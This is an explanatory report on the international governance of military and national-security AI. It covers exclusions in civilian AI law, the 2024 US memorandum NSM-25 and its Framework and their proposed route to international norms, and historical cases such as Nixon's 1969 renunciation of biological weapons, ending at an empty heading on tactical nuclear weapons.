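# International governance of military and national security AI, and the part a US memorandum could play in it

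## What is military and national security AI, and why do most AI rules leave it out?

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use, whether to schedule truck repairs, search surveillance footage or select targets. National security AI also includes the AI that intelligence services and other security agencies use. States have discussed international rules for parts of this field since 2014 but have agreed on little that is binding. One idea is that a leading power could bind its own agencies first and other states would follow. The United States issued NSM-25, its national security memorandum on AI, on 24 October 2024, partly with that aim. In June 2026 President Trump rescinded it and issued NSPM-11 in its place.

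No treaty defines military and national security AI. Russia pointed out in 2025 that international law contains no agreed definition of an AI-based weapon. States that met in Geneva in June 2026 to discuss "AI in the military domain" were still debating what the phrase covers.

### What armed forces and security agencies use AI for

Much military and national security AI is used for routine work. The UN Secretary-General's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025), a summary of governments' views, lists logistics, maintenance, procurement and training alongside the uses that worry people. Five of the more sensitive uses come up repeatedly in the international talks.

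Intelligence analysts use software to search more material than they could themselves. The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 so that image recognition could pick out vehicles and people in drone video that analysts had no time to watch.

Decision-support systems advise commanders. They combine sources such as satellite images, phone signals and social media posts to produce an analysis, a prediction or a recommendation. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, gives an example in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*. In some armed forces, a computer estimates how many civilians a planned strike would kill or injure, and the commander weighs that figure with other information. A person still makes the decision, but people under stress tend to trust a machine's output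 even when other evidence contradicts it, which is known as automation bias. The ICRC warns that the person may end up approving the machine's output without properly questioning it.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the last century, is a simple example. It circles over an area, detects the signal of an enemy radar and dives into the radar without anyone approving that particular target.

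Both defenders and attackers also use AI in cyber operations. Defenders use it to spot intruders in the networks of power grids and other critical infrastructure. In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the company's Claude model to carry out much of an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations.

The stakes are highest in nuclear early warning. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missile launches, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. The system was automated but not AI in today's sense. Several governments told the Secretary-General that they feared the integration of AI into nuclear command, control and communications, and many states raised the concern that faster machines leave people less time to decide.

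### How the civilian rules exclude the field

Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the European Union's AI Act of 2024 as the first legally binding international regulation of AI. Article 2(3) of the Act excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a public body or a private company. For example, the Act bans AI systems that build facial recognition databases by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras, but an intelligence agency that runs such a system purely for national security does not breach the Act.

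Many products have both civilian and military users, and whether the Act applies depends on how they are used. The Act applies when a firm sells face recognition software to police forces, but it does not cover an army's use of the same software, whether or not the software is modified. If the army later lends a system of its own to the police, the Act covers the police use, and the police must ensure that the system complies. A firm that sells one product to both markets must also comply.

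The Act excludes national security but covers public security, and a counter-terrorism investigation could plausibly be either. According to a December 2024 analysis on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, negotiators settled the exception only in the final stage of their talks, and national and public security are hard to separate in practice. The Act defines 68 terms, but "military" and "national security" are not among them.

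In the Act's preamble, EU legislators justified excluding national security on the grounds that it remains the sole responsibility of member states under the EU treaties and has its own operational needs. For defence, they added that public international law is the "more appropriate" framework for AI in the use of lethal force. This argument assumes that international law is adequate for that purpose, which is disputed.

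The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, completed its own AI treaty in September 2024. The treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) excludes "matters relating to national defence", which the European Commission (2025) traces to the organisation's founding Statute. A state "shall not be required to apply" the treaty to national security activities, but may choose to. The clause adds an understanding that national security activities will still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions.

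*Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Opinio Juris, 2024), a legal critique, calls the national security clause a "blanket exemption". That is slightly too strong given the understanding added to the clause, but the understanding mostly refers to duties states already have. A government that relies on the clause does not have to follow the treaty's own articles on transparency, oversight and accountability.

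In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The preamble of its resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), limits both to "the non-military domain". Negotiations had begun in January, but according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), the explicit limit did not appear until the draft of 24 June. It is narrower than the European limits because the resolution does not also exclude intelligence or police agencies.

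Divisions among experts, as well as legal competence and secrecy, help explain why most AI rules leave out military AI. In *Architecture Without an Architect*, a review of a book on global AI governance, Chesterman (2026) observes that civilian AI, military AI and the most advanced AI have each had their own community of experts. The military discussion started first, around 2009, among people worried about robotic weapons. These fields are getting harder to keep separate because armed forces now buy general-purpose models from commercial laboratories. Chesterman's example is the public quarrel in early 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which did not want Claude used for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance.

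### The law that applies anyway

Armed forces that use AI are still bound by older, more general law. The UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024) affirmed that the UN Charter, international humanitarian law and human rights law apply throughout the life cycle of military AI. Most governments accept this, but Iran said in its submission to the Secretary-General that it was premature to assert that these bodies of law apply in full.

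International humanitarian law is the law of armed conflict. Its rule of distinction permits attacks on combatants and military objectives and forbids attacks on civilians. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions requires those who plan an attack to take constant care to spare civilians, for example by checking the target and choosing the weapon and timing that will harm them least.

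None of these rules mentions AI, but the ICRC reads them as constraining it. People must make the legal judgments and are responsible for them, whatever software they consult. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon must therefore be able to predict its effects with reasonable certainty, which means knowing what its sensors detect, what kind of object it will attack and how it may fail. If a weapon relies on machine learning so opaque that no user can predict its effects this way, the ICRC considers it indiscriminate by nature and so already unlawful. In a later position paper, the ICRC (2026) is slightly more cautious, writing that opacity "potentially" makes a weapon indiscriminate.

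Humanitarian law also applies before any fighting begins. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The ICRC argues that this requirement covers software that influences how soldiers use weapons, and it wants states to review decision-support systems as well. The weakness of Article 36 is that each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result. The United States never ratified the protocol, though it reviews its weapons under its own policy.

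Human rights law applies in both peacetime and war. It therefore covers steps taken long before an attack, including how a government collects a system's training data and whom it watches to get that data.

### Does the exception leave rights unprotected?

After the Geneva meeting of June 2026, the campaign groups ARTICLE 19, which works on freedom of expression, and Privacy International complained that delegates had talked almost entirely about humanitarian law (Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism*). Military systems draw on biometric records, facial recognition results and patterns of movement taken from mass surveillance. Delegates treated this data as a neutral technical input, although collecting it must have a legal basis and be necessary and proportionate. They hardly discussed the companies that supply the models and the cloud computing.

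They propose building on the civilian frameworks and adding special rules only where military conditions require them. Privacy International's *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) goes further, urging states to reject "national security" as a blanket justification and to suspend the use of AI, including decision-support systems, in decisions on force until international rules and safeguards exist.

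The first proposal has a difficulty. Joris and colleagues want to build on frameworks that include the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe treaty, whose drafters deliberately left defence out. Governments could copy the principles, but they would have to reverse a choice they made only recently.

The opposing view is that existing law is enough. Russia argued this most fully in its 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General. It saw "no convincing grounds" for new restrictions or for adapting humanitarian law, and argued that states should address concerns by applying the present rules in good faith. It added that automation can make weapons more accurate and remove errors caused by an operator's fatigue or emotions. India and Israel did not go as far, but they also stressed existing obligations and AI's potential to improve compliance with them.

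This reply is more convincing for attacks than for data. Distinction and proportionality govern a strike whatever technology is used, but they do little to protect a person whose phone records ended up in a training set years before any war. The reply is also incomplete for attacks. The Secretary-General concluded that important questions about how the law applies remain open, and JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that even arms manufacturers have asked for more legal clarity. However, the campaigners also insist that human rights law already binds armed forces. The exclusions mainly remove the mechanisms that would make such duties specific and let an outsider check them.

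### From national policy to treaty

States that want more specific rules can choose among several kinds of instrument. Such a rule might require that an operator always be able to switch off an autonomous weapon.

A government can adopt the rule as national policy by ordering its own forces to follow it. This is quick and can be detailed, but the next government can cancel the order. Several governments can announce the rule together in a political declaration. This creates an expectation that they will follow it and some embarrassment for a state that doesn't, but no legal obligation. They can also agree on a confidence-building measure, a step that lowers the risk of miscalculation without limiting weapons. For example, they might open a hotline for accidents or tell one another how they test the switch. The strongest option is a legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or a protocol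 to one, which states must obey once they join. It takes longest to negotiate and does not bind states that stay out.

A norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave, and it can grow out of any of these. States need not adopt them in order. Some governments told the Secretary-General that voluntary norms could become legal commitments later, and Chesterman notes that human rights law developed in much this way, from commitments that many states accepted because they demanded little. Iran prefers to go straight to binding agreements, while Russia considers even voluntary "rules of conduct" premature.

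The choice of forum matters as much as the choice of instrument, because forums make decisions differently. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty forum of 128 states that hosts the talks on autonomous weapons, works by consensus, so any one state can block a decision. The First Committee, the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament, decides by majority vote, so objecting states can be outvoted.

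Requiring consensus gives military powers a reason to take part, since nothing can pass against their will, but it also lets any of them stop the work. Russia calls the CCW group the best forum for the subject, partly because it decides by consensus. The UN General Assembly can adopt disarmament resolutions by majority vote, but these are only recommendations. A majority could also start treaty negotiations, but the states that voted against them could decline to join the treaty. Summits outside the UN, such as the REAIM meetings on responsible military AI that the Netherlands began in 2023, also avoid a veto, because governments that support the final text can endorse it even if others do not sign.

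## What did the 2024 US memorandum order, and how was it meant to lead to international rules?

NSM-25 was an instruction from President Biden to his own government. It created no duties for other countries, and any later president could cancel it. President Trump did so in June 2026, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

Biden called for the memorandum in his October 2023 executive order on AI, and his staff spent about a year on it. The memorandum is public except for a classified annex, which deals mainly with threats from adversaries. It concentrates on frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that perform close to the best available at the time. Private companies build these models largely without government money, so much of the text is about how security agencies can obtain them quickly. According to *The Biden Administration's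 National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, early US strategy papers on nuclear weapons and space directly inspired the drafters.

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has three objectives. The first is for the United States to lead the world in developing "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", which the memorandum pursues through visas for foreign researchers, secure chip supplies, protection against espionage and voluntary testing of new models by the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute. The second is for the government to use powerful AI for national security, with appropriate safeguards. The third is to keep building a "stable and responsible framework to advance international AI governance" with a wide range of allies and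 partners. Biden added that the country should measure its success partly by its leadership in developing effective global norms.

The memorandum does not give its objectives equal attention. The section on international governance fills about one of the official text's more than twenty pages and contains a single task with a deadline.

### The strategy that the State Department had to write

According to the opening of Section 5, the United States had helped establish the regimes against the spread of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and had shaped internet governance, and AI would likewise need "new global norms and coordination mechanisms". Under the next clause, American diplomacy on AI was to make systems safer worldwide, promote democratic values, prevent misuse in national security contexts and widen access to the benefits. The government "shall advance international agreements",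 but the clause does not specify whether these should be legally binding.

The memorandum gave the State Department 120 days to write a strategy to advance international norms on AI. The department had to coordinate with the Pentagon, the Commerce and Homeland Security departments, the US mission to the United Nations and the US Agency for International Development. The strategy had to cover relations with allies and partners, give guidance on engaging competitors, and outline an approach to the UN, technical organisations and the G7 group of large democracies.

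Two further clauses governed its content. Under the first of them, the strategy had to promote "internationally shared definitions, norms, expectations, and standards" that were as consistent as possible with American domestic rules and with several existing instruments:

- the G7's code of conduct of October 2023 for companies that develop advanced AI
- the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a club of mostly rich countries
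- the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which the United States sponsored and China co-sponsored
- the Political Declaration, the non-binding US-led statement on military AI

Only the Political Declaration deals with armed forces. The State Department would have had to adapt the others or use them mainly as evidence that governments could agree.

The other clause, which dealt directly with national security, said the strategy was to promote responsible use of AI in that field and "advance the norms and practices established by this memorandum", along with the measures in the Political Declaration. This is the memorandum's clearest statement that Biden's government wanted other countries to accept rules it had first written for itself.

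The strategy was due on 21 February 2025, according to the law firm Alston & Bird's *President Biden Signs First National Security Memorandum Focused on AI*. Biden had left office a month earlier. Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on his first day, and on 23 January he ordered officials to review immediately all the actions agencies had taken under it, according to the text on CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces US legal texts. NSM-25 was one of those actions, so it was already under review when the strategy was due.

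The State Department does not appear to have published the strategy, which should have explained how American rules would become international ones. There is no public sign that the department finished it, though it may have, since section 5 did not require publication. The plan is described publicly only in the memorandum, its companion Framework and officials' remarks.

### The rules for American agencies

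The White House published its *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) on the same day as the memorandum. The Framework covered AI inside national security systems, roughly the government systems used for intelligence, military command and weapons. Other federal systems stayed under rules the White House budget office had issued in March 2024. The Framework was kept separate from the memorandum so that a committee of deputy heads from the security agencies could update it without a new presidential order.

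The Framework listed nine prohibited uses. For example, agencies could not use AI with the intent or purpose of unlawfully suppressing free speech, or of inferring someone's religion or political identity from biometric data alone. They also could not let AI make the final decision on a person's immigration status.

Several of the prohibitions allow the banned practice under certain conditions. Agencies could still use AI to estimate how many civilians a planned strike would kill, the practice that worries the ICRC, but only if the system had been rigorously tested and trained staff oversaw it and were responsible for the estimates. The Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* notes that agencies could also issue intelligence reports based solely on AI output if they warned the reader.

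The nuclear rule was stricter. Agencies could not let AI replace the human "in the loop" in any step "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. Besides the launch decision itself, this covered carrying out the order and critical work that informs the president, which could include judging a missile warning like the one Petrov dismissed in 1983. AI could still have a role in nuclear command, such as analysing satellite data, as long as a person remained in the loop. The Framework did not specify how much time or independent information that person needed. About three weeks later, Biden and President Xi Jinping of China made a joint statement on human control of nuclear weapons.

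Agencies could pursue "high-impact" uses, the category below prohibited uses, if they followed a set of minimum practices. A use counted as high-impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks to, among other things, national security, international norms, human rights or safety. Uses presumed to be high-impact included tracking people in real time by biometrics alone for military or police action, classifying someone as a suspected terrorist, and running malicious software that rewrites its own code in risky ways without human oversight.

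An intelligence agency that wanted a model to suggest names for a terrorist watchlist first had to write an assessment of the purpose, the expected benefits and the possible failures, and show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, it was not supposed to use the model. It had to check the quality of the data, or get a sufficient description from the supplier if it could not see the training data. It then had to test the model in realistic conditions and, "to the extent practicable", have it evaluated by officials who had not helped to develop it. The agency also had to look for unlawful discrimination, train the operators, guard against automation bias and name the people accountable for decisions. It had to keep monitoring the model during use. Agencies had 180 days to start following these practices, including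 for systems they already used.

An agency's Chief AI Officer could waive any of the practices for up to a year and could renew the waiver. The officer had to find in writing that compliance would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations, or do exceptionally grave damage to national security. The head of the department and the president's national security adviser had to be told within three days. The public would learn only the total number of waivers each year and how many were active. The waiver power did not cover the nine prohibitions, which included the nuclear rule.

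For autonomous weapon systems, the Framework deferred to the Pentagon's existing policy, the autonomy directive. It did require military uses of AI to adhere to the Political Declaration. The declaration bound no state in international law, but this requirement meant that American agencies had to follow it, at least while the Framework stood.

### How American rules were supposed to spread

Neither document explains how these rules would lead to an international agreement, but the documents and what officials and outside experts said at the time suggest four steps.

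1. The United States binds its own agencies. The memorandum orders this outright and the Framework supplies the detail. In the White House's *Background Press Call* (2024), held the evening before publication, an official described the emphasis as "making commitments ourselves as a government".

2. Allies adopt similar rules. The memorandum asks for "broad international support" for rules that reinforce the American approach, but it does not say that allies should copy the Framework or that they should go first. Readers supplied much of that idea. In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2024), a set of comments on the text from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Vivek Chilukuri wrote that the United States could offer the world a model. Igor Mikolic-Torreira of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, took one purpose of the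 memorandum to be helping other nations "do the same", in reactions published by CSET (2024).

3. The partners settle on shared definitions and tests. Shared definitions and standards are in the text, as part of the State Department's task. Tests appear in a more limited form. The Pentagon had 150 days to study whether the United States could develop and share AI with selected allies, and the study had to propose ways of testing jointly built systems that handled classified information. The memorandum does not call for a common test that allies would apply to all their own military AI.

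4. The United States seeks wider agreement from that base. The text orders the government to advance international agreements, work through the UN and prepare guidance on competitors. The sequence, in which a bloc of allies agrees first and then approaches its rivals, is an inference.

The weakest link is between the first and second steps, because the memorandum gives no reason why an ally would adopt American rules. One possible reason is that a country operating an AI system jointly with American forces needs rules compatible with theirs. But the memorandum does not make accepting the rules a condition of sharing technology. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, offered a different reason in the speech that launched the memorandum, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024). He argued that the United States could not lead the world if people did not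 trust its systems. Trust might persuade other countries to buy American AI, but whether it would persuade them to restrict their own is less clear.

Officials also gave a domestic reason for the rules. Agencies that do not know what the law permits tend to avoid experimenting, so clear limits should speed up adoption. Sullivan compared this to the early railways, where safety standards let trains run faster. A White House (2024) fact sheet lists shaping international norms among the memorandum's aims, but on the press call an official described the memorandum as having only "a nod" to diplomatic efforts. When asked whether the United States would sign up to a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which the UN wanted by 2026, the officials pointed to the Framework, the Political Declaration and the autonomy directive, and neither accepted nor rejected a ban.

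The least developed part of the approach was how it would reach China. CSIS suggested that some provisions might complement diplomatic overtures, and gave the example of the nuclear rule, which American and Chinese officials had probably discussed as a subject in Geneva in May 2024. Owen Daniels of CSET counted the memorandum among the "costly signals" Washington had sent about its intention to use military AI responsibly. A costly signal requires a government to give something up, so a government is unlikely to send one unless it is sincere. Daniels left open whether competitors would believe the signal or make similar commitments.

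The Framework placed only modest limits on the United States, though. It allowed waivers and left weapons to an older policy, and the next president could withdraw it. The nuclear rule had no waiver, but it banned something few American officials wanted to do anyway. A sceptical Chinese reader could have concluded that the United States was giving up very little.

### Whether rivals and partners would follow

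Many experts who commented in the autumn of 2024 read the whole memorandum in terms of competition with China. CSIS noted that the text never names China, although most of it describes how the United States intends to outcompete China. Hanna Dohmen of CSET wrote that the rivalry "looms large as a backdrop". Paul Scharre of CNAS observed that much of the text concerns the risk of falling behind and the need to adopt AI faster, so he considered it significant that the drafters acknowledged accidents at all.

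Sullivan's speech had the same tension. He said the United States should always be willing to talk to China about AI, but warned that America's rivals were "unlikely to be bound by the same principles". If that was right, setting an example could bring allies along but would not restrain the countries whose restraint mattered most. In a collection of reactions published by Just Security (2024), an online forum on law and national security, Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that competitors would not respect American limits. He said the government should therefore keep reviewing its list of prohibited and high-impact uses so that it did not restrict the country too much.

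The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024) reached the opposite conclusion. The institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, welcomed much of the text but warned against a purely competitive approach. Its policy specialist Hamza Chaudhry argued that Washington had to work actively with strategic competitors as well as allies, since without their cooperation it would be harder to build the stable international framework that the memorandum called for. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, similarly argued in the Just Security collection that talk of having to "win the competition for the 21st century" would not help improve relations with China.

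The memorandum gave Chaudhry's argument some support, because it required the State Department's strategy to include guidance on engaging competitors. How much support depended on what that guidance would have been. Bill Drexel of CNAS called such engagement one of the trickier issues in AI diplomacy and noted that the talks with China had not yet led to any tangible action.

Daniel Castro (2024) was more critical of the international part in *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology. He praised the measures to support American industry but judged the section on global governance the weakest and "more aspirational than practical". He argued that the European Union was already adopting stricter rules of its own, that American proclamations were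 unlikely to sway China, and that China's investment in infrastructure counted for more in the Global South than American talk of norms.

The European reason is less persuasive for military AI than for AI in general. The EU's AI Act excludes defence and national security, so it left allies free to copy the Framework for their armed forces and intelligence services. The argument about the Global South is stronger, and others besides Castro made it. Drexel wrote in the Just Security collection that the United States talked a great deal about norms and risks while China concentrated on building skills and infrastructure in poorer countries, which could eventually give China more influence over the norms too. Geoffrey Gertz of CNAS added that American export controls on advanced chips had made several governments fear that Washington wanted to decide alone who could have advanced AI, and that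 some had responded by trying to build AI that did not depend on the United States. Governments with that fear are unlikely to adopt rules written in Washington.

Thompson Chengeta, a professor of international law at Liverpool John Moores University, called the memorandum a positive step and thought other states should consider similar practices, but argued in Just Security that only treaties could fill the gap in the law. He proposed a framework convention on military AI, with separate protocols for technologies such as autonomous weapons. He also criticized the memorandum for mentioning international law without naming the relevant branches. That criticism goes too far, because section 4.2 names international humanitarian law and human rights law, though it omits others on his list, such as international criminal law.

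### Secrecy, oversight and the next president

The lawyers and civil liberties advocates in the Just Security collection were mainly concerned with whether American agencies would follow the rules. Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, described national security AI as a "double black box" because the algorithms are hard to understand and the agencies using them work in secret. Agencies had to send several reports to the president or the national security adviser, but they were not required to report to Congress. Rosen objected that intelligence agencies would oversee their own waivers, and noted that there was no external oversight board.

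Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, thought most of the prohibitions were very narrow. The Framework barred agencies from targeting people "based solely" on their exercise of constitutional rights, but an agency could usually find some additional reason. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union made the same criticism and added that people harmed by an AI system had no right to be told or to seek redress. DFRLab's *National Security Memorandum (NSM) on Artificial Intelligence* also records concern about narrow prohibitions. It is a line-by-line commentary organised by the Atlantic Council, a think tank, and its support is only partly independent because Patel and Toomey were among its ten contributors.

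Some experts were less critical. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write the White House's earlier Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, was encouraged that the Framework had a list of prohibited uses at all. The Blueprint had contained an exception for national security. Patel also credited the administration with addressing national security uses of AI, which the EU's AI Act does not cover.

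The criticisms of secrecy apply to the international plan as well as to Americans' rights. An ally deciding whether to adopt the Framework would want to know whether it worked, and a rival would want to know whether the Pentagon followed it, but neither could learn much from an annual count of waivers. Deeks argued that close allies, like Congress, should try to find out how the government was carrying out the memorandum, but its text gave them no formal way to do so.

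The documents came out less than two weeks before the election. Patel called the possibility that a new administration would drop them "the elephant in the room", and Pugh noted that Republicans were already calling for the repeal of the 2023 executive order. But in CSIS's *Fireside Chat* (2024), a December interview after Trump's victory, Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, predicted far more continuity than change, because most of the ideas were not particularly partisan and both parties wanted to compete with China. The following month, Zach Shaw pointed out in *The National Security Memo on AI* (2025) that Trump could rescind the memorandum on his first day.

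Trump waited almost seventeen months to replace the memorandum. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* (Nguyen and Horowitz, 2026) gives two separate assessments of the replacement, which partly support Buchanan's view. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity than change in the policies for American agencies. Vinh Nguyen, formerly of the National Security Agency, lists pressing for shared international norms as a feature of Biden's approach, which he contrasts with the new one. The parts that Buchanan thought both parties could support were mostly about adopting AI and competing with China. The international strategy lacked that expected bipartisan support, and its deadline passed a month into Trump's term.

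## When has one country's policy become an international rule?

A government's orders to its own army have become international law before. In April 1863, during the American Civil War, President Lincoln issued the Lieber Code, which told Union soldiers how to treat prisoners, civilians and enemy property. Several European governments wrote similar manuals for their own armies. Diplomats drew on the code for a draft declaration at Brussels in 1874 and then for the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907, which are still in force. Some later national policies have spread much faster, while others have been adopted by few countries other than allies of the one that announced them.

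### How a national policy spreads

One route is persuasion followed by imitation, which Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). Campaigners or officials, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, first persuade a few governments to adopt a standard. If enough governments adopt it, others follow with less persuasion, because their leaders want foreign governments and their own citizens to think well of them. Eventually officials follow the standard out of habit and rarely debate it.

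Finnemore and Sikkink thought that this tipping point seldom comes before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. Which states adopt it also matters. A "critical state" is one whose absence would compromise the norm's purpose. In the campaign against anti-personnel landmines, a country that neither made nor used mines was not critical. Britain and France produced them, so their decision to back a ban in 1997 mattered more. But not every critical state has to join. The United States, Russia and China all stayed out of the landmine treaty, and most other states joined anyway.

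A national policy can also give negotiators a text to work from, as the Lieber Code did. The country that wrote the text has an advantage in the talks, since its forces already comply with it. The Framework that accompanied NSM-25, with its nine prohibited uses, was detailed enough to serve as a starting text for negotiations.

Allies may adopt a country's policy for practical reasons. Armed forces that fight together need compatible procedures, and NATO members agree on common standards for things such as ammunition and radio messages. An exporter can also attach rules to what it sells. From 2015 the United States required governments that bought its armed drones to agree to use them in line with international law. Such conditions only work on buyers who have no other supplier. Iraq, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates all bought armed drones from China, which set fewer conditions.

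Finally, national practice can become customary law, which binds states without a treaty. This happens only when states generally and consistently follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. In September 1945, President Truman claimed the oil and other resources of the continental shelf off the American coast. Other coastal states made similar claims, and in 1958 states wrote the rule into a treaty. In 1969, the International Court of Justice treated Truman's proclamation as the starting point of the law on the continental shelf.

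Truman's policy spread easily because every government that copied it gained a piece of seabed, whereas a government that copies a policy of restraint gives something up. That government may also insist that its restraint is voluntary, which prevents a custom from forming. No state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, but in 1996 the International Court of Justice could not find a customary ban on their use because states disagreed deeply about whether this record reflected a legal duty.

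### Illustration: when restraint pays

Reciprocal restraint means that one state holds back in the hope that its rival will do the same. Whether the rival does so depends on what each side expects to gain. In a simple game that illustrates this, two rival states each decide whether to hold back or race ahead with a new weapon. The table shows one state's payoffs, using invented numbers, and the other state faces the same choices.

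| | Other state restrains | Other state races |
|---|---|---|
| **This state restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **This state races** | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be this state's estimate of the chance that the other will restrain itself. Restraint then has an expected value of 4*p*, since it is worth nothing if the other state races. Racing has an expected value of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is better when 4*p* is greater than *p* + 2, which means when *p* is above 2/3.

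Suppose two states each get 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. When each thinks the other is as likely to race as to hold back, the expected payoff is 2 from restraint and 2.5 from racing, so both race, although both would have preferred mutual restraint. Now suppose one state adopts a public policy of restraint, and its rival's estimate of the chance that it will hold back rises from 50 to 80 per cent. The rival now expects 3.2 from restraint and 2.8 from racing, so it holds back too. This is the situation in which a unilateral policy can work. The state that moves first takes a risk, because it gets nothing if its rival is not convinced and races.

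The result changes if racing alone yields 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the weapon would give its only owner a decisive advantage. Racing is then worth 3*p* + 2, which is greater than 4*p* for any possible value of *p*. Even a rival that is certain of the leader's restraint gets 5 from racing and only 4 from restraint. A unilateral policy can raise *p*, but in this case it cannot by itself make restraint the better choice for the rival.

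Repetition can help if each side can see what the other is doing. Suppose the states face the second version of the game every year, and each restrains itself until it catches the other racing, after which it races forever. A state that cheats gains 1 for each year that it goes undetected and loses 2 in every year after that. If detection takes one year, a state gains nothing overall by cheating as long as it values each year at least a third as much as the one before. If detection takes ten years, it must value each year at least about 90 per cent as much as the one before, which few governments do.

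### Biological weapons, 1969

The clearest case of a national renunciation leading to a treaty began in April 1969. According to the National Security Archive, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked that month for a review of American chemical and biological weapons, partly because he anticipated criticism of the programmes at home. The review soon had an international purpose too, as the National Security Council staff wrote that the new policy should be a foundation for both military doctrine and American negotiating positions on arms control. The State Department's document guide, *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, also records a warning from Charles Yost, the US representative at the UN, that the delegation would be in considerable difficulty if the policy remained unsettled.

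President Nixon announced the result on 25 November 1969. His order, set out in the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), was secret at the time. It renounced the use of all biological weapons, lethal or incapacitating, and confined the American programme to defensive research such as immunisation. The Pentagon had to recommend how to dispose of existing stocks. Scientists could still study offensive uses of germs when defence required it, and the CIA had to keep watching what other countries were doing.

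Nixon was more cautious about limiting chemical weapons, which the United States kept to deter and answer chemical attacks. He reaffirmed the US promise not to use lethal chemical weapons first and extended it to incapacitating ones. The National Security Archive's summary states that he also ended all offensive chemical programmes, but this does not match the order.

Under the order, the United States was also to associate itself with the "principles and objectives" of a draft convention on biological warfare that Britain had presented in Geneva on 26 August. The American policy thus put a superpower behind an ally's proposal, but did not supply the idea or the first text of the treaty. The support was believable because the United States was giving up the weapons whether or not anyone else did. In his public *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), Nixon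 also promised to send the Senate the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. He said this would "reinforce our continuing advocacy of international constraints".

In February 1970 Nixon extended the renunciation to toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce. The Soviet Union had insisted that one treaty cover both chemical and biological weapons, but it dropped this demand in March 1971. In August the two superpowers submitted identical drafts. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972, less than two and a half years after Nixon's announcement, and entered into force in March 1975. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological and toxin weapons, and almost every state has joined.

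The United States lost little by giving up biological weapons. It had nuclear weapons for retaliation, and its officials doubted the value of germs that act slowly and can drift with the wind. They also had a selfish reason to want a ban, because biological weapons were cheap enough for much poorer countries to copy.

Soviet leaders judged the weapons differently. Soon after signing the convention, they set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that secretly developed biological weapons and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, which the government blamed on contaminated meat. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

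The convention gave other governments little chance of proving a violation. It has no inspectors, and a state that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that despite Nixon's renunciation, he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were hiding their own programme better. If their superiors thought the same, the renunciation had failed to raise *p*. But the Soviet Union may also have wanted a weapon that its rival had given up, in which case a more convincing renunciation would not have helped.

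The policy created a strong international rule, and no government today openly claims a right to possess biological weapons. But it did not stop the rival programme that most worried the United States.

### Tactical nuclear weapons, 1991

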